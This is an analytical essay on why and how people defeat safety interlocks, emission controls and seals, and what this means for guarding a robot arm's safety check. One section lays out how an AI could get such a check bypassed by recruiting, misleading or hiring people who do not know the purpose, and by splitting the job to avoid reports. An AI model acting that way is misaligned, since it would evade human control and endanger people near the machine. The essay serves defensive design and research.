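A machine that cuts or presses metal usually has a guard between the operator and the moving parts. If the guard is a door, a switch detects whether the door is closed, and the machine won't run while it is open. Engineers call this an interlock. Like the enable input on a motor drive, it only allows the machine to run, so anyone who can fake the closed-door signal can run the machine with the door open.

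In a survey for Germany's industrial accident insurers, respondents estimated that people had defeated just under 37% of protective devices in metalworking firms, either permanently or for a time (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*). About 65% of the 940 respondents were the insurers' inspectors or safety specialists, and the others were attending training courses. The safety specialists who worked inside the firms gave a lower estimate of just under a third. The survey relied on opinions because the insurers' accident statistics had no code for defeated safeguards, and a full count would have meant inspecting about 133,000 firms.

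These figures record what people believed, so the true share could be higher or lower. An inspector can miss a defeated safeguard if the operator restored it before the visit, and an accident investigator may remember the worst firms most clearly.

DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, repeated the survey across all industries between 2020 and 2022. Its *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports the answers of 839 people, most of them safety professionals, whom the organisers reached through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media. Respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% only for certain tasks and 10% permanently. Permanent defeat is more dangerous because it can injure someone who doesn't know the guard is disabled.

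The 37% figure is a share of devices and the 27% figure is a share of machines, so the difference between them doesn't show that the problem shrank. Suppose 100 machines have four protective devices each, and people have defeated 37% of the devices, or 148. Those 148 devices must belong to at least 37 machines. So if machines have similar numbers of devices, the earlier estimate implies that at least 37% of metalworking machines had a defeated safeguard. The later estimate for wood and metalworking firms was 39.6%, which gives no sign of a fall. However, 57.3% of the respondents thought defeating had become rarer over the previous ten years, while 18.5% thought it had become more common.

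### Who defeats a guard, and why

Apfeld and colleagues also collected details of 202 machines with defeated safeguards, mostly from inspectors on routine visits. The inspectors filled in the questionnaire only when they found or heard of a defeat, so these cases can't show how common the practice is. The sample also over-represents tampering that a visitor can see. Of 126 answers about the method, 92 concerned the switch on a guard and only 4 concerned altered software.

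A typical bypass took about 12 minutes. About three quarters of bypasses didn't require making or buying anything, and people could quickly undo 90% of them, which would leave an inspector little to find. But 69% of people who defeated a safeguard for a special task, such as setting up the machine, left it that way for automatic production. The owner of a robot arm might similarly bypass its check to retrieve a dropped vial and never reconnect it.

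The operators usually defeated the safeguards themselves, although they were the people most likely to get hurt. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), they rated the resulting danger at 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. More than 80% of operators did not feel unsafe. Apfeld and colleagues attribute this to experience, because each shift without an accident makes the practice seem safer.

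Almost a third of operators regarded the safeguard as harassment and thought the machine didn't need one. About a quarter named faster work as the benefit of bypassing it, and a similar share wanted a better view of what the machine was doing. Operators considered the bypass necessary for the work in about 9% of cases, and only 3% regarded it as a sporting challenge.

Employers tolerated the defeat of safeguards in almost 60% of the 202 cases, and in 14% operators were expected to do it. In the later survey, half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard. Where superiors tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that it affected 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and 36.8% reported an accident caused by it, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. Tolerance may encourage defeats, but machines that are awkward to use could also lead to both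 defeats and tolerance.

Technicians defeat safeguards for different reasons from operators. To find a fault, a technician may need to watch the machine move with the guard open. When DGUV asked which tasks most often led people to defeat a safeguard, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults, and 51.1% named repairs. More than a fifth had seen a manufacturer's employees defeat a safeguard at the respondent's firm, often while installing or testing a new machine. Several said the manufacturer's fitters had explained to staff how to do it.

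The main difference between a technician's bypass and an owner's is that other people may keep using the technician's after she leaves. It may help her for an hour, but if she demonstrates it, the people who use the machine every day can repeat it.

### Diesel pickups without emission controls

A guard switch is a very simple safeguard, so the 12-minute figure is weak evidence of how long it would take to bypass a proof checker. Diesel trucks are a closer comparison, because owners usually have to change software as well as hardware to defeat the trucks' safeguards.

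Modern diesel pickups have filters and catalysts that clean the exhaust, and an engine computer that manages them. US law forbids removing or disabling these controls. An owner who removes the filter generally also needs a "delete tune", a file that reprograms the engine computer to run without the missing parts and keep the warning light off. An inspector who looks underneath can still see that the parts are gone.

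The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces this ban. EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates that owners removed all the emission controls from 557,478 of the heavier pickups between 2009 and 2019. DieselNet's *US EPA confirms widespread emission tampering in diesel pickups* (2020) says this was apparently the first attempt anywhere to measure the scale of such tampering.

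The agency's staff estimated the number of altered trucks from tune sales. They assumed that each tune sold meant one altered truck, because sellers typically lock each copy to a single vehicle's identification number, a form of pairing that protects their product.

The staff knew of 57 product lines. They had sales records from manufacturers for 18, records from distributors for 27, and no data for the other 12. A distributor's records cover only part of a product's sales, so the staff assumed they represented 25%, 50% or 75% of the total. If a distributor had sold 1,000 copies and the assumed share was 50%, they counted 2,000 trucks. Records directly support 352,109 of the trucks, and the staff extrapolated the other 205,369 in this way.

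The total equals about 15% of the 3.8 million diesel pickups of this size, model year 2003 or later, on the register in 2016. The records alone give 9%. Both percentages compare a decade of sales with a single year's fleet, and some buyers may never have installed what they bought. But the count leaves out the 12 product lines without data, sellers the agency didn't know about, and trucks whose owners changed the software but kept the filters. EPA therefore presents the figure as a summary of its investigations rather than an estimate of how common tampering is. Even so, it shows that hundreds of thousands of people will pay for an illegal bypass that requires new software.

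Some owners tampered with the controls to avoid the cost and time of maintaining them, and others did so to get more power, better fuel economy or a customised truck. Many did so before the controls wore out, as about half of the trucks were no more than three years old at the time.

Much of the harm falls on people other than the owner. The agency expects the altered trucks to emit an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides over their remaining lives, and this pollution spreads widely. The same may be true of a robot arm if its owner works at a distance and its rule protects somebody else. Danger to oneself is also a weak deterrent, at least when accidents are rare, as the factory operators show.

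As of 2020, the law allowed civil penalties of up to $4,819 for an individual who tampered with a vehicle and up to $48,192 for a manufacturer or dealer. But federal investigators can't inspect half a million trucks, so they concentrated on the companies that made and sold the tunes. They had resolved more than 70 cases involving over a million defeat devices of various kinds.

Federal policy has since shifted in owners' favor. In August 2025 the agency urged manufacturers to change software that sharply reduces a diesel engine's power when its exhaust-cleaning fluid runs out or the system develops a fault. Such a change would remove one reason to tamper. In January 2026 the Justice Department made tampering less risky by announcing that it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostics, although civil penalties remained in the law.

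### How a bypass becomes a product

A repair shop can use the same equipment and experience for every customer, while an owner who wants to alter one truck has to learn everything for that truck alone. National Law Review describes a 2017 settlement with Abbyland Trucking, which ran both a truck repair centre and a refrigerated transport business. The government alleged that the company had installed engine tuning products on its own and its customers' trucks, in some cases as early as 2011. Abbyland paid a $75,000 penalty and started a recall to remove the products.

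The shop doesn't need to know how to write a tune either, because one company writes the software, another makes pipes to replace the filters, online dealers sell both, and a local mechanic fits them. Only the person who first works out how to reprogram the engine computer needs rare skill.

German factories have a smaller version of this market. Many guard switches work with a matching part on the door, called an actuator, and a spare actuator can make an open door appear closed. Switch manufacturers told Apfeld and colleagues in confidence that they sold far more actuators than switches. Some of the extra actuators must have been genuine replacements, but the researchers also found ten cases in which the machine's manufacturer had supplied the means to defeat its safeguard.

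A market changes the cost of a bypass in a way that we can calculate. Let *F* be the cost of developing the method, *n* the number of devices on which people use it, and *m* the cost of applying it to one more device. Then:

cost per device = *F*/*n* + *m*

The agency's estimate of 557,478 trucks covers 45 product lines, an average of 12,388 trucks per line. The table shows each buyer's share of the cost of developing a tune if that cost is $500,000, an invented figure.

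| Number of buyers | Development cost per buyer |
|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 |
| 100 | $5,000 |
| 1,000 | $500 |
| 12,388 | $40 |

A lone owner would not spend $500,000 to alter a pickup, but 12,388 buyers splitting that cost would each pay only about $40. If the manufacturer made the engine computer twice as hard to crack, *F*, the cost of cracking it, would rise to $1 million, and each buyer would pay only about $40 more.

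The result is different if a bypass needs new parts, because *m* doesn't shrink as the market grows. In the earlier example of an arm with paired drives, the owner had to spend 2,800 euros on a new controller and six new drives. Suppose one person spends 50,000 euros developing a replacement kit, and another spends the same amount developing software that disables the check on the original parts.

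| Number of buyers | Software only | Replacement kit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,500 euros | 5,300 euros |
| 500 | 100 euros | 2,900 euros |
| 5,000 | 10 euros | 2,810 euros |

The kit costs about twice as much as the software with 20 buyers and 281 times as much with 5,000. If the maker expects to sell many arms, it should therefore worry most about bypasses that people can copy as a file.

The maker can also force an attacker to repeat some of the work on every arm. If all arms share one secret key, the attacker extracts it once, and that cost is part of *F*. If each arm has its own key, and extracting a key takes a specialist ten hours at 100 euros an hour, then *m* rises by 1,000 euros. The price of the service can't fall below that, however many people buy it. This works only if the attacker needs the key, which he doesn't if he finds a software flaw that lets him skip the check on every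 arm.

The calculation also suggests that a new product's record may be misleading. When only a few dozen proof-gated arms exist, hardly anyone has a reason to develop a bypass, so they may go years without one. The same checker could become cheap to bypass once the product sells in the thousands.

Some people develop a method because they need it themselves, not for money, and then publish it, as owners of openpilot cars can do with modified safety firmware. In that case *F* is the developer's spare time, and everyone else can use the method for free.

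### Seat belts and insulin pumps

In the early 1970s most American drivers did not wear seat belts. Federal regulators responded by requiring new cars of the 1974 model year to have either protection that worked automatically or an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts.

Belt use was higher in these cars than in earlier models, but many drivers hated the interlock. A bag of shopping on the passenger seat could prevent the car from starting, because a sensor registered it as a person. Some drivers kept the belts fastened and sat on them. Others disconnected the interlock or had a mechanic do it. In October 1974 Congress barred regulators from requiring the interlock or a warning buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds.

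Although the interlock was easy to defeat, political opposition is what ended it. Drivers encountered it on every trip, and nearly all of those trips would have been safe without it. A proof-gated device is vulnerable to the same opposition if its owners see hundreds of refusals and never see the accidents that the refusals prevent. They may then persuade legislators or the maker to remove the check from every device at once.

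Some owners have a much better reason to want unrestricted control. People with type 1 diabetes must take insulin, and too much or too little can kill them. An insulin pump delivers it continuously, but for years the patient had to decide the dose. Around 2015, patients and their relatives began connecting pumps to glucose sensors and small computers that adjusted the dose every few minutes. At the time, no company sold a comparable system in the United States.

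Many patients who used their own software to control their insulin pumps relied on older Medtronic models, which accepted radio commands without properly verifying the sender. Medtronic closed this gap in later models, so patients looked for old pumps second-hand. The open connection helped them control their blood sugar, but it could also let a nearby attacker change their dose, so Medtronic recalled the affected pumps in the United States in 2019. In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared Tidepool Loop, an app that grew out of the patients' software, which gave people a lawful way to get the same function.

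These patients had time, a strong motive and often professional skills, and they shared their instructions for free. A maker that locks out such people without offering what they need leads some of its most capable customers to develop bypasses. It also makes its older products more attractive. If the first version of a robot arm has no checker and the second does, owners may prefer the first.

### Reducing the reason to bypass

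Early rules for interlocks focused on making them hard to defeat. According to Apfeld and colleagues, the European standard EN 1088 required interlocks that people could not defeat "in a simple manner", meaning by hand or with a readily available object such as a screw, key or coin. A 2005 draft amendment added spare actuators and ordinary tools to the list.

ISO 14119, the international standard that replaced EN 1088 in 2013, also requires the designer to consider whether anyone will have a reason to defeat the interlock. If so, the designer should try to remove that reason, for example by adding a safe operating mode for a task that the guard makes impossible. If a reason remains, the designer has to make defeat harder. Possible measures include mounting the switch where people can't reach it, using coded actuators, and programming the machine to stop if the door doesn't open and close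 when it should.

To find the motives, the designer goes through every task that people will perform on the machine and asks what they would gain by doing it without the safeguard. DGUV offers an assessment matrix for this purpose. For the robot arm, part of the assessment might look like this:

| Task | Effect of the check | Gain from a bypass | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a vial in the rack | None that the owner notices | Almost nothing | None needed |
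| Picking up a vial dropped in the strip where people work | Arm refuses to enter | Saves clearing it by hand | Very slow mode that runs only while a person holds a switch |
| Calibrating the joints | Some positions are unavailable | Full range of movement | Separate rule for when nobody is near |
| Moving a large batch | Arm moves slowly | More vials per hour | Give the checker data on all six joints |

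The last row depends on where the check sits. A check in the drive may be harder to bypass than one in the controller, but it slows the arm more, which gives the owner more reason to bypass it.

Wrong refusals create a similar incentive. Suppose an arm makes 500 movements a day, the checker wrongly refuses 1% of them, and the owner loses three minutes to each refusal, or 15 minutes a day. If he spends 12 minutes on a bypass, the average for a factory guard, he recovers that time on the first day. If the bypass takes ten hours, he recovers the time after 40 working days, or after 400 if the designer reduces wrong refusals to 0.1%. For an owner who thinks only about his time, that reduction has the same effect as making the bypass take ten times as long.

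The evidence that this approach works on real machines is suggestive but weak. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), an article from a German body that deals with safety standards, attributes many defeats to machines that have no safe way to carry out setup or troubleshooting. The cases that Apfeld and colleagues collected fit this explanation. Of the 100 machines whose safeguards people had defeated during automatic operation, 60 lacked a safe way to make necessary adjustments by hand. For special tasks such as setting up, the figure was 63 out of 82.

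But inspectors collected these details only for machines with defeated safeguards. To tell whether a safe mode prevents defeats, we would also need to know how many of the other machines had one. If 60% of all metalworking machines lacked such a mode, finding that 60 out of 100 machines with defeated safeguards lacked it would show no connection.

Differences between types of safeguard provide some further support. In DGUV's later survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, compared with 14.9% for protective devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when someone reaches through a beam. A light barrier doesn't block the view and needs no opening or closing, so operators have less reason to defeat it. But it is also harder to defeat with simple means, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

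Adding a special mode can give people a way around the safeguards. Some machine tools have a "process observation" mode, which lets an operator watch the work with fewer protections active. Apfeld and colleagues report that operators often misuse it on machines that have it. Similarly, if a slow mode for retrieving dropped vials were fast enough for ordinary work, the owner could leave the arm in that mode all day.

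Stricter rules can also backfire. The researchers found more defeated safeguards on machines built from 1995 onwards, when a European directive on machine safety became binding. They suspect that many manufacturers were unsure how to comply and enclosed their machines more completely, which made the machines harder to use and gave operators a new reason to defeat the guards. This explanation is a guess, since newer machines may also have been more common in the firms the inspectors visited.

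Even a machine with a safe mode for every task may not satisfy the people who use it. Of the 100 machines with safeguards defeated during automatic operation, 40 had safe provisions for manual work. Operators of some of these machines complained that the guard slowed them down or blocked their view. The researchers doubted one complaint about visibility, because coolant and flying metal chips hide the workpiece on a machining centre whether the door is open or not. An engineer who filled in the assessment matrix at a desk could easily have missed that complaint. In about half of the 202 cases, the firm had not considered the wishes of operators or maintenance staff when it bought the machine.

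## What changes when an AI directs people?

People who defeat machine guards or emission controls usually want something from the machine, and they either know how it works or can buy a method from someone who does. An AI could give both a reason and a method to a person who has neither. Wang and colleagues left hardware attacks out of their proof, but an AI could carry out such an attack by directing people, without needing a robot.

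An AI could give someone with access to the arm technical knowledge, such as which socket accepts commands and in what format. It could help them troubleshoot, for example by working out from a video why a joint shakes after they have fitted a new drive. It could give them a motive through payment, argument, threats or a false story. It could also divide the job among several people, so that one orders the drive, another collects the parcel and a third fits it, and none of them learns why.

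Each placement of the check relied on the bypasser lacking some of these. The table is an estimate based on the designs in earlier sections.

| Place of the check | What an untrained bypasser probably lacks | What an AI can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Planning software | Software that sends paths to the controller, and a substitute planner | A hand to plug in a cable |
| Controller | The arm's dimensions and calibration, and the format of the setpoints | A new board and someone to connect it |
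| Enable input of a drive | Knowledge of the right terminals | Someone to change the wiring |
| Separate motor drive | Experience in tuning motors and finding faults | New drives and access to the cables |
| Sealed joint or paired part | Fine manual skill and special tools | The skill, the tools and the parts |

An AI that directs people weakens the check in the planning software the most. An owner who bypassed this check used to lose the original planner, and with it the arm's ability to follow spoken instructions. He loses much less if the AI helping him can also plan the arm's movements.

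The technician already has the skill, the tools and a reason to open the case, so wherever the check sits, its security against her has relied on her having no motive to bypass it. An AI wouldn't have to teach her anything, but it would need to give her a convincing work order.

### Programming a robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) is the best-known test of how much an AI helps people with unfamiliar hardware. The company split eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and gave each a four-legged robot that had to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the other had only the internet. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

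Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and reading its sensors. There were several ways to connect, and some of the information online was wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, abandoned the easiest method, and had still not connected by lunch. The organisers eventually gave them a hint.

In a sequel with the same title, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) let a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, do the programming alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. On four tasks that had taken the teams 181 and 361 minutes, the model took 9 minutes and 35 seconds on average. The model available for the first experiment could not do these tasks by itself. The robot still failed to bring the ball back, because that required quick corrections as the ball rolled.

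If the controller accepted paths from any computer, an owner could bypass a check in the planning software with a few actions much like the researcher's. The experiment is therefore some evidence that this bypass no longer needs a programmer. It is much weaker evidence about checks placed elsewhere, because the robot dog accepted commands from anyone who found the right connection, and nobody had to forge a signature, open a housing or tune a motor. The evidence is also limited because Anthropic was testing its own product and the first experiment compared only two teams on one day.

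### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found a different result for manual work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

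Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). That difference could easily be chance, but so few people finished in either group that the trial could also easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had assumed before the trial that 40.4% would succeed with the models and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

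The intermediate results favour the models a little. The group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. In an analysis that pooled the tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with models (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Some skills are probably easier to learn by watching someone's hands than by reading a description.

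The trial didn't measure hardware bypass either. Growing cells and fitting a motor drive both take practice, but feedback on the drive comes faster. Contamination in a dish may take days to show, while a badly tuned joint shakes as soon as it moves, so the owner of an arm can try many more corrections in an evening. But one wrong connection can destroy a drive. Also, nothing in the laboratory was built to resist tampering, as sealed joints and paired parts are. So neither the 5.2% nor the speed-up with the robot dog can serve as an estimate for the arm.

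### Following instructions with one's hands

Smaller studies measure more directly how well people carry out physical instructions from an AI. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025), people trying a short physical task for the first time succeeded in 70% of attempts with an AI guiding them, compared with about 29% with paper instructions and 20% with no help. The gap between AI guidance and paper instructions suggests that help with troubleshooting adds something beyond written knowledge. People who had done the task once with the AI then succeeded in two thirds of attempts without it. But the tasks took only about three minutes, and the unrounded success rate with paper instructions, 28.57%, is two in seven, which suggests that the groups were small.

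In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) used a browser game to test a broken-down robot's requests for help. A language model wrote a single message, and the player then had to steer the robot, fetch an object or connect two of the robot's parts, without being able to ask a question. Only some players saw labels for the parts, rooms or controls they needed. Across 560 attempts by 70 people, players succeeded 73.9% of the time with the labels and 57.5% without them.

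If a job took three such steps, and each succeeded independently, players without labels would complete it 19% of the time (0.575³). Being able to ask questions and send photographs should raise that figure for a real helper, though having to use a screwdriver instead of a mouse should lower it.

The person's judgement still matters. Ash and Hu (2026), in *WIP*, followed one electrical engineering student who used a language model to find faults in physical circuits. The sessions went well when the student led the work and firmly corrected the model's misunderstandings. A fourth-year student can do that, but an owner who has never seen a circuit diagram may follow a wrong instruction and burn out a part.

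These results suggest that AI helps most when parts are easy to recognise and mistakes are immediately obvious, as with cables, terminals and separate drives. Moving a tiny chip under a microscope doesn't meet those conditions, so a sealed joint or a paired part probably keeps more of its protection.

### Giving someone a reason

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI with professional fundraisers. Participants received a £1 bonus and then had a text conversation with either an AI model or one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Afterwards they could give any part of the bonus to the charity. On average, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence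 more.

In the related experiments on political opinions, the AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could deliver. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while expert debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

A false story might work as well as a true one. Whether participants felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (correlation 0.05). If an AI falsely told a technician that the maker had recalled the arm's drives, she might not be able to detect the lie from the conversation, but unlike the participants, she could phone the maker to check.

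Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also very different from altering a machine. The participants had volunteered for a paid study, the cause was respectable, and they risked nothing. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect on a new decision to donate. That fading matters more for a bypass that takes several weeks of evenings, during which the helper can have second thoughts, than for one that takes ten minutes.

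There is less evidence from outside experiments. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot in 2021 that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot called the plan wise and told him he could do it. He was later caught in royal grounds with a crossbow, and according to Krook, the judge considered the chatbot's encouragement part of the reason for the crime. Chail already had the intention, so the case shows a chatbot reinforcing a plan more than recruiting someone. AI agents being tested have also pressured a real person who maintains a piece of software.

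### Hiring people who don't know the purpose

An AI with a budget may not need to persuade anyone. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets software hire people for physical tasks. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes how people list their skills and location, AI agents find them through a programming interface, and payment arrives in a digital currency. The article also says the site is probably a joke. According to its founder's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, the site reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks, or 4 cents per user.

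In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 of the site's listings from that month. Software posted 99 of them, though a person may have been directing the software. The median pay was $25 per worker. One job was to bring an item to a named person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another group of listings was for people to phone a public library and send their answers to an address where a program could collect them.

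Hardly any of the listings resembled work on a machine, and only 14 required someone to be at a particular place. Few jobs seem to have gone ahead. Mehta and Deshkumar report that 0.8% of places were filled, although elsewhere they count 295 filled places, which would be 2.4% of the 12,049 on offer. YeckehZaare (2026) searched the site and two competitors at the end of May for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* and found the competitors nearly empty. An AI trying to get a motor drive replaced would probably do better to call an ordinary repair firm.

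Workers on RentAHuman see the task but not its purpose. Mehta and Deshkumar found that simple rules could catch many of the abusive listings because they mentioned things like creating accounts or sharing passwords. A request to replace a motor drive contains no such references.

This ignorance also weakens the law as a deterrent. Krook explains that under the principle of the innocent agent, a person who unknowingly carries out part of a crime is generally not guilty of it. The AI can't be guilty either, because the law doesn't treat it as a person, and its user may never have asked for the crime. Krook proposes holding users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, but that would hardly cover replacing a drive, which technicians do every week.

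Dividing a job carries a risk for the AI, because each additional person might become suspicious. Suppose that one person who understood the whole plan would have a 40% chance of reporting it, while each of five people who saw only one step would have a 5% chance. The chance that at least one of the five reports it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, so dividing the job helps the AI. If each has a 10% chance instead, the combined chance rises to 41%, and dividing the job no longer helps. These probabilities are invented, and no study seems to have measured the real ones.

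Hiring also creates records. Of the 779 listings for actual tasks that YeckehZaare analysed, 48.5% asked for physical action, 37.1% wanted photographs as proof and 30.9% wanted proof of the worker's identity. Of the 72 listings whose posters the site labelled as agents or bots, 75% asked for physical action, but nobody had verified the labels, and the listings came from only 20 names. An AI can't see the bench, so it has a reason to demand photographs. Each one is a dated picture of the bypass that investigators could later find.

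### Cheap expertise and borrowed hands

AI seems to remove much of the protection that came from the rarity of skill. A bypass once affordable only when thousands of buyers shared the development cost might become affordable for a single arm. But an AI still seems to need time and money to get people to do the physical work, and those people are witnesses.

The rough figures below, whose prices and hours are all invented, show how far the first conclusion holds. The parts for the second and third rows cost the same as in the earlier example, and an expert charges 100 euros an hour.

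| Check to bypass | Parts | Expert's time | Total | Total if AI replaces 90% of the expert's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning software | 100 euros | 20 hours | 2,100 euros | 300 euros |
| Controller | 1,000 euros | 30 hours | 4,000 euros | 1,300 euros |
| Controller with paired drives | 2,800 euros | 40 hours | 6,800 euros | 3,200 euros |

The cost of the first bypass falls by 86% and the cost of the last by 53%. A designer who expects expertise to become cheap should therefore rely more on parts and physical work that must be paid for with every bypass, and less on keeping formats or calibration secret.

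AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but that may not help much here, because a question about tuning a new motor drive looks like an ordinary repair question and usually is one.

The second conclusion depends on whether the owner or the AI wants the bypass. If the owner wants it, the AI doesn't need to recruit anyone. He can do the work himself in his garage, with no witnesses, and the only question is how much skill he lacks. If the AI wants it and the owner doesn't, the AI has to find someone with access, give that person a reason to help, and rely on nobody telling the owner. In a laboratory with several staff, someone would probably question a stranger who came to replace a working drive. Evidence about skill therefore matters most in the first case, and evidence about persuasion and hiring matters most in the second.

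### What a direct experiment would measure

No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI helps people bypass a check on a machine that moves. Researchers could build four versions of a small, harmless robot arm, with the check in the planning software, the controller, the drives or a sealed joint. They could ask volunteers with no training in electronics to move the gripper into a marked strip that the check should keep it out of, and randomly give some an AI and others only the internet.

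The main result would be the share who succeeded with each version. Researchers should also record the hours, the money spent on parts, the number of parts destroyed and how well the arm worked afterwards. An inspector who didn't know which arms people had altered could then look for traces. Hong and colleagues' trial shows why tracking every intermediate step would be worthwhile, since researchers learn little from comparing final successes when almost nobody finishes.

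The experiment would need about 60 people in each group, or 480 for all four versions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 10% to 30% at the usual significance level. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 430 people in each group. Researchers could reduce these numbers by first running a small pilot to find which versions are neither trivial nor nearly impossible for beginners.

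Testing motive would require a separate study of working technicians whose employers had agreed to it. Each technician would receive a request to replace a drive that contains a check with one that doesn't. Some requests would come as a plain work order and others from an AI that could answer questions. Some technicians would get the whole job, while others would get one part of it. The researchers would count how many did the work, how many refused and how many called the maker first, and would stop the job before anyone switched the arm on.

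## What can seals, tamper sensors and key erasure do?

An owner with enough time, money and help can bypass the robot arm's check wherever it sits. The designer can still try to make the bypass visible afterwards, or make the arm react during the attempt.

Tamper resistance makes interference difficult, as a safe's thick steel does. Tamper evidence makes interference leave a trace. The foil under a medicine bottle's cap tears easily, for instance, and hardly anyone can repair it. Tamper response makes the device act when its sensors detect interference. Banks, for example, keep cryptographic keys in small computers that erase the keys if someone opens the case.

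Paired drives and sealed joints resist tampering even if nobody is watching. Evidence of tampering is useless until someone looks at it, and a tamper response helps only if the device can destroy something the intruder needs.

### How well seals work

A seal is a strip of tape, a loop of wire, a plastic strap or an electronic device fixed across an opening. On the arm, a seal might cover the screws of each joint's housing. Johnston and Garcia explain in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* that a seal only records that an intruder was there. It doesn't delay him as a lock does or report him immediately as a burglar alarm does. They define defeating a seal as opening it and then resealing it, with the original or a counterfeit, without being detected. Tearing it off doesn't count, because an inspector would notice that it was gone.

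A team at Los Alamos, an American government laboratory, spent years attacking seals. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, by team members Johnston and Garcia, reported that they had learned to defeat all 94 seals they studied. In *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, Johnston (2006) reported that the team had defeated all 244 seals studied by then. The most expensive cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, and some had nuclear uses.

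One well-practised person using the fastest attack on each seal needed a median of 43 seconds and an average of 1.4 minutes to defeat it. Tools and supplies cost a median of $5. Devising the attack took a median of 12 minutes, though becoming proficient often took much longer. More expensive seals were hardly better, since each extra dollar in price added an average of only 0.3 seconds to the attack time.

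It is less certain that inspectors would have missed all these attacks. The team developed 393 of them but tested only 7% in rigorous blind tests with the seals' users or inspectors, and another 7% informally. For 52%, the users saw a demonstration or heard a briefing and agreed that the attack would work. For the remaining 34%, the team had nobody to test against and relied on its own judgement. But the tests may have made inspectors look better than they are. Johnston and Garcia note that managers often sent their best inspectors, who knew they were looking for tampering.

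Closer inspection reveals more attacks, but not all of them. Johnston and Garcia classified 289 successful attacks by how closely an inspector would have to look to detect them, from the usual check to advanced forensic analysis. They knew of no technology that could reveal about 15% of them. But Johnston reports that 60% of the team's 393 attacks had simple and inexpensive countermeasures. Many of these changed how people install and inspect the seal, not the seal itself. He recommends that inspectors practise on seals that someone has already attacked.

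### Seals on New Jersey's voting machines

In *Security Seals on Voting Machines*, Appel studied the AVC Advantage, an electronic voting machine used in New Jersey. The machine's safety depended on seals and on the people who checked them. *Insecurities and Inaccuracies of the Sequoia AVC Advantage 9.00H DRE Voting Machine* (Appel, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2008) showed that someone could install fraudulent firmware on it in seven minutes. This resembles replacing the part of the arm that contains its checker.

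In New Jersey in 2004, a numbered plastic strap sealed each ballot cartridge, and poll workers were supposed to write the number on an official report. According to Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008*, dozens of these reports showed that poll workers forgot about half the time. Without a record of the number, an inspector can't tell the original strap from a new one.

After Appel reported on the machines to a court, the judge asked how the state would protect them. According to Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008*, the state's answer was to add three pieces of tape, a wire seal and a screw cap. Appel had never tried to defeat a seal before. On the blog Freedom to Tinker, he recounts that he experimented in his basement and could defeat all of them after about a day.

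Appel's day of work in the basement doesn't show how many poll workers would have noticed. But Johnston reached a similar conclusion when the plaintiffs in a lawsuit asked him to assess the state's plans. CTVotersCount's *NJ chain of custody six unsuccessful attempts to seal voting machines* quotes his finding that the necessary skills, time and resources were widely available.

Training inspectors is another difficulty in a public election. Appel argues on Freedom to Tinker that witnesses from the parties and the public must be able to learn to detect tampering with the seals in use. He knew of no place that had tried this and wasn't sure it was practical. The maker of a robot arm could more easily train its own inspectors, since it could do so privately, but it would have to persuade owners to let them in.

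### The chance of catching a bypass

Suppose a bypass leaves a trace with probability 0.9, inspectors visit a random 10% of arms each year, and an inspector who examines an arm with a trace recognises it with probability 0.8. The chance of catching a given bypass within a year is then

0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072, or 7.2%.

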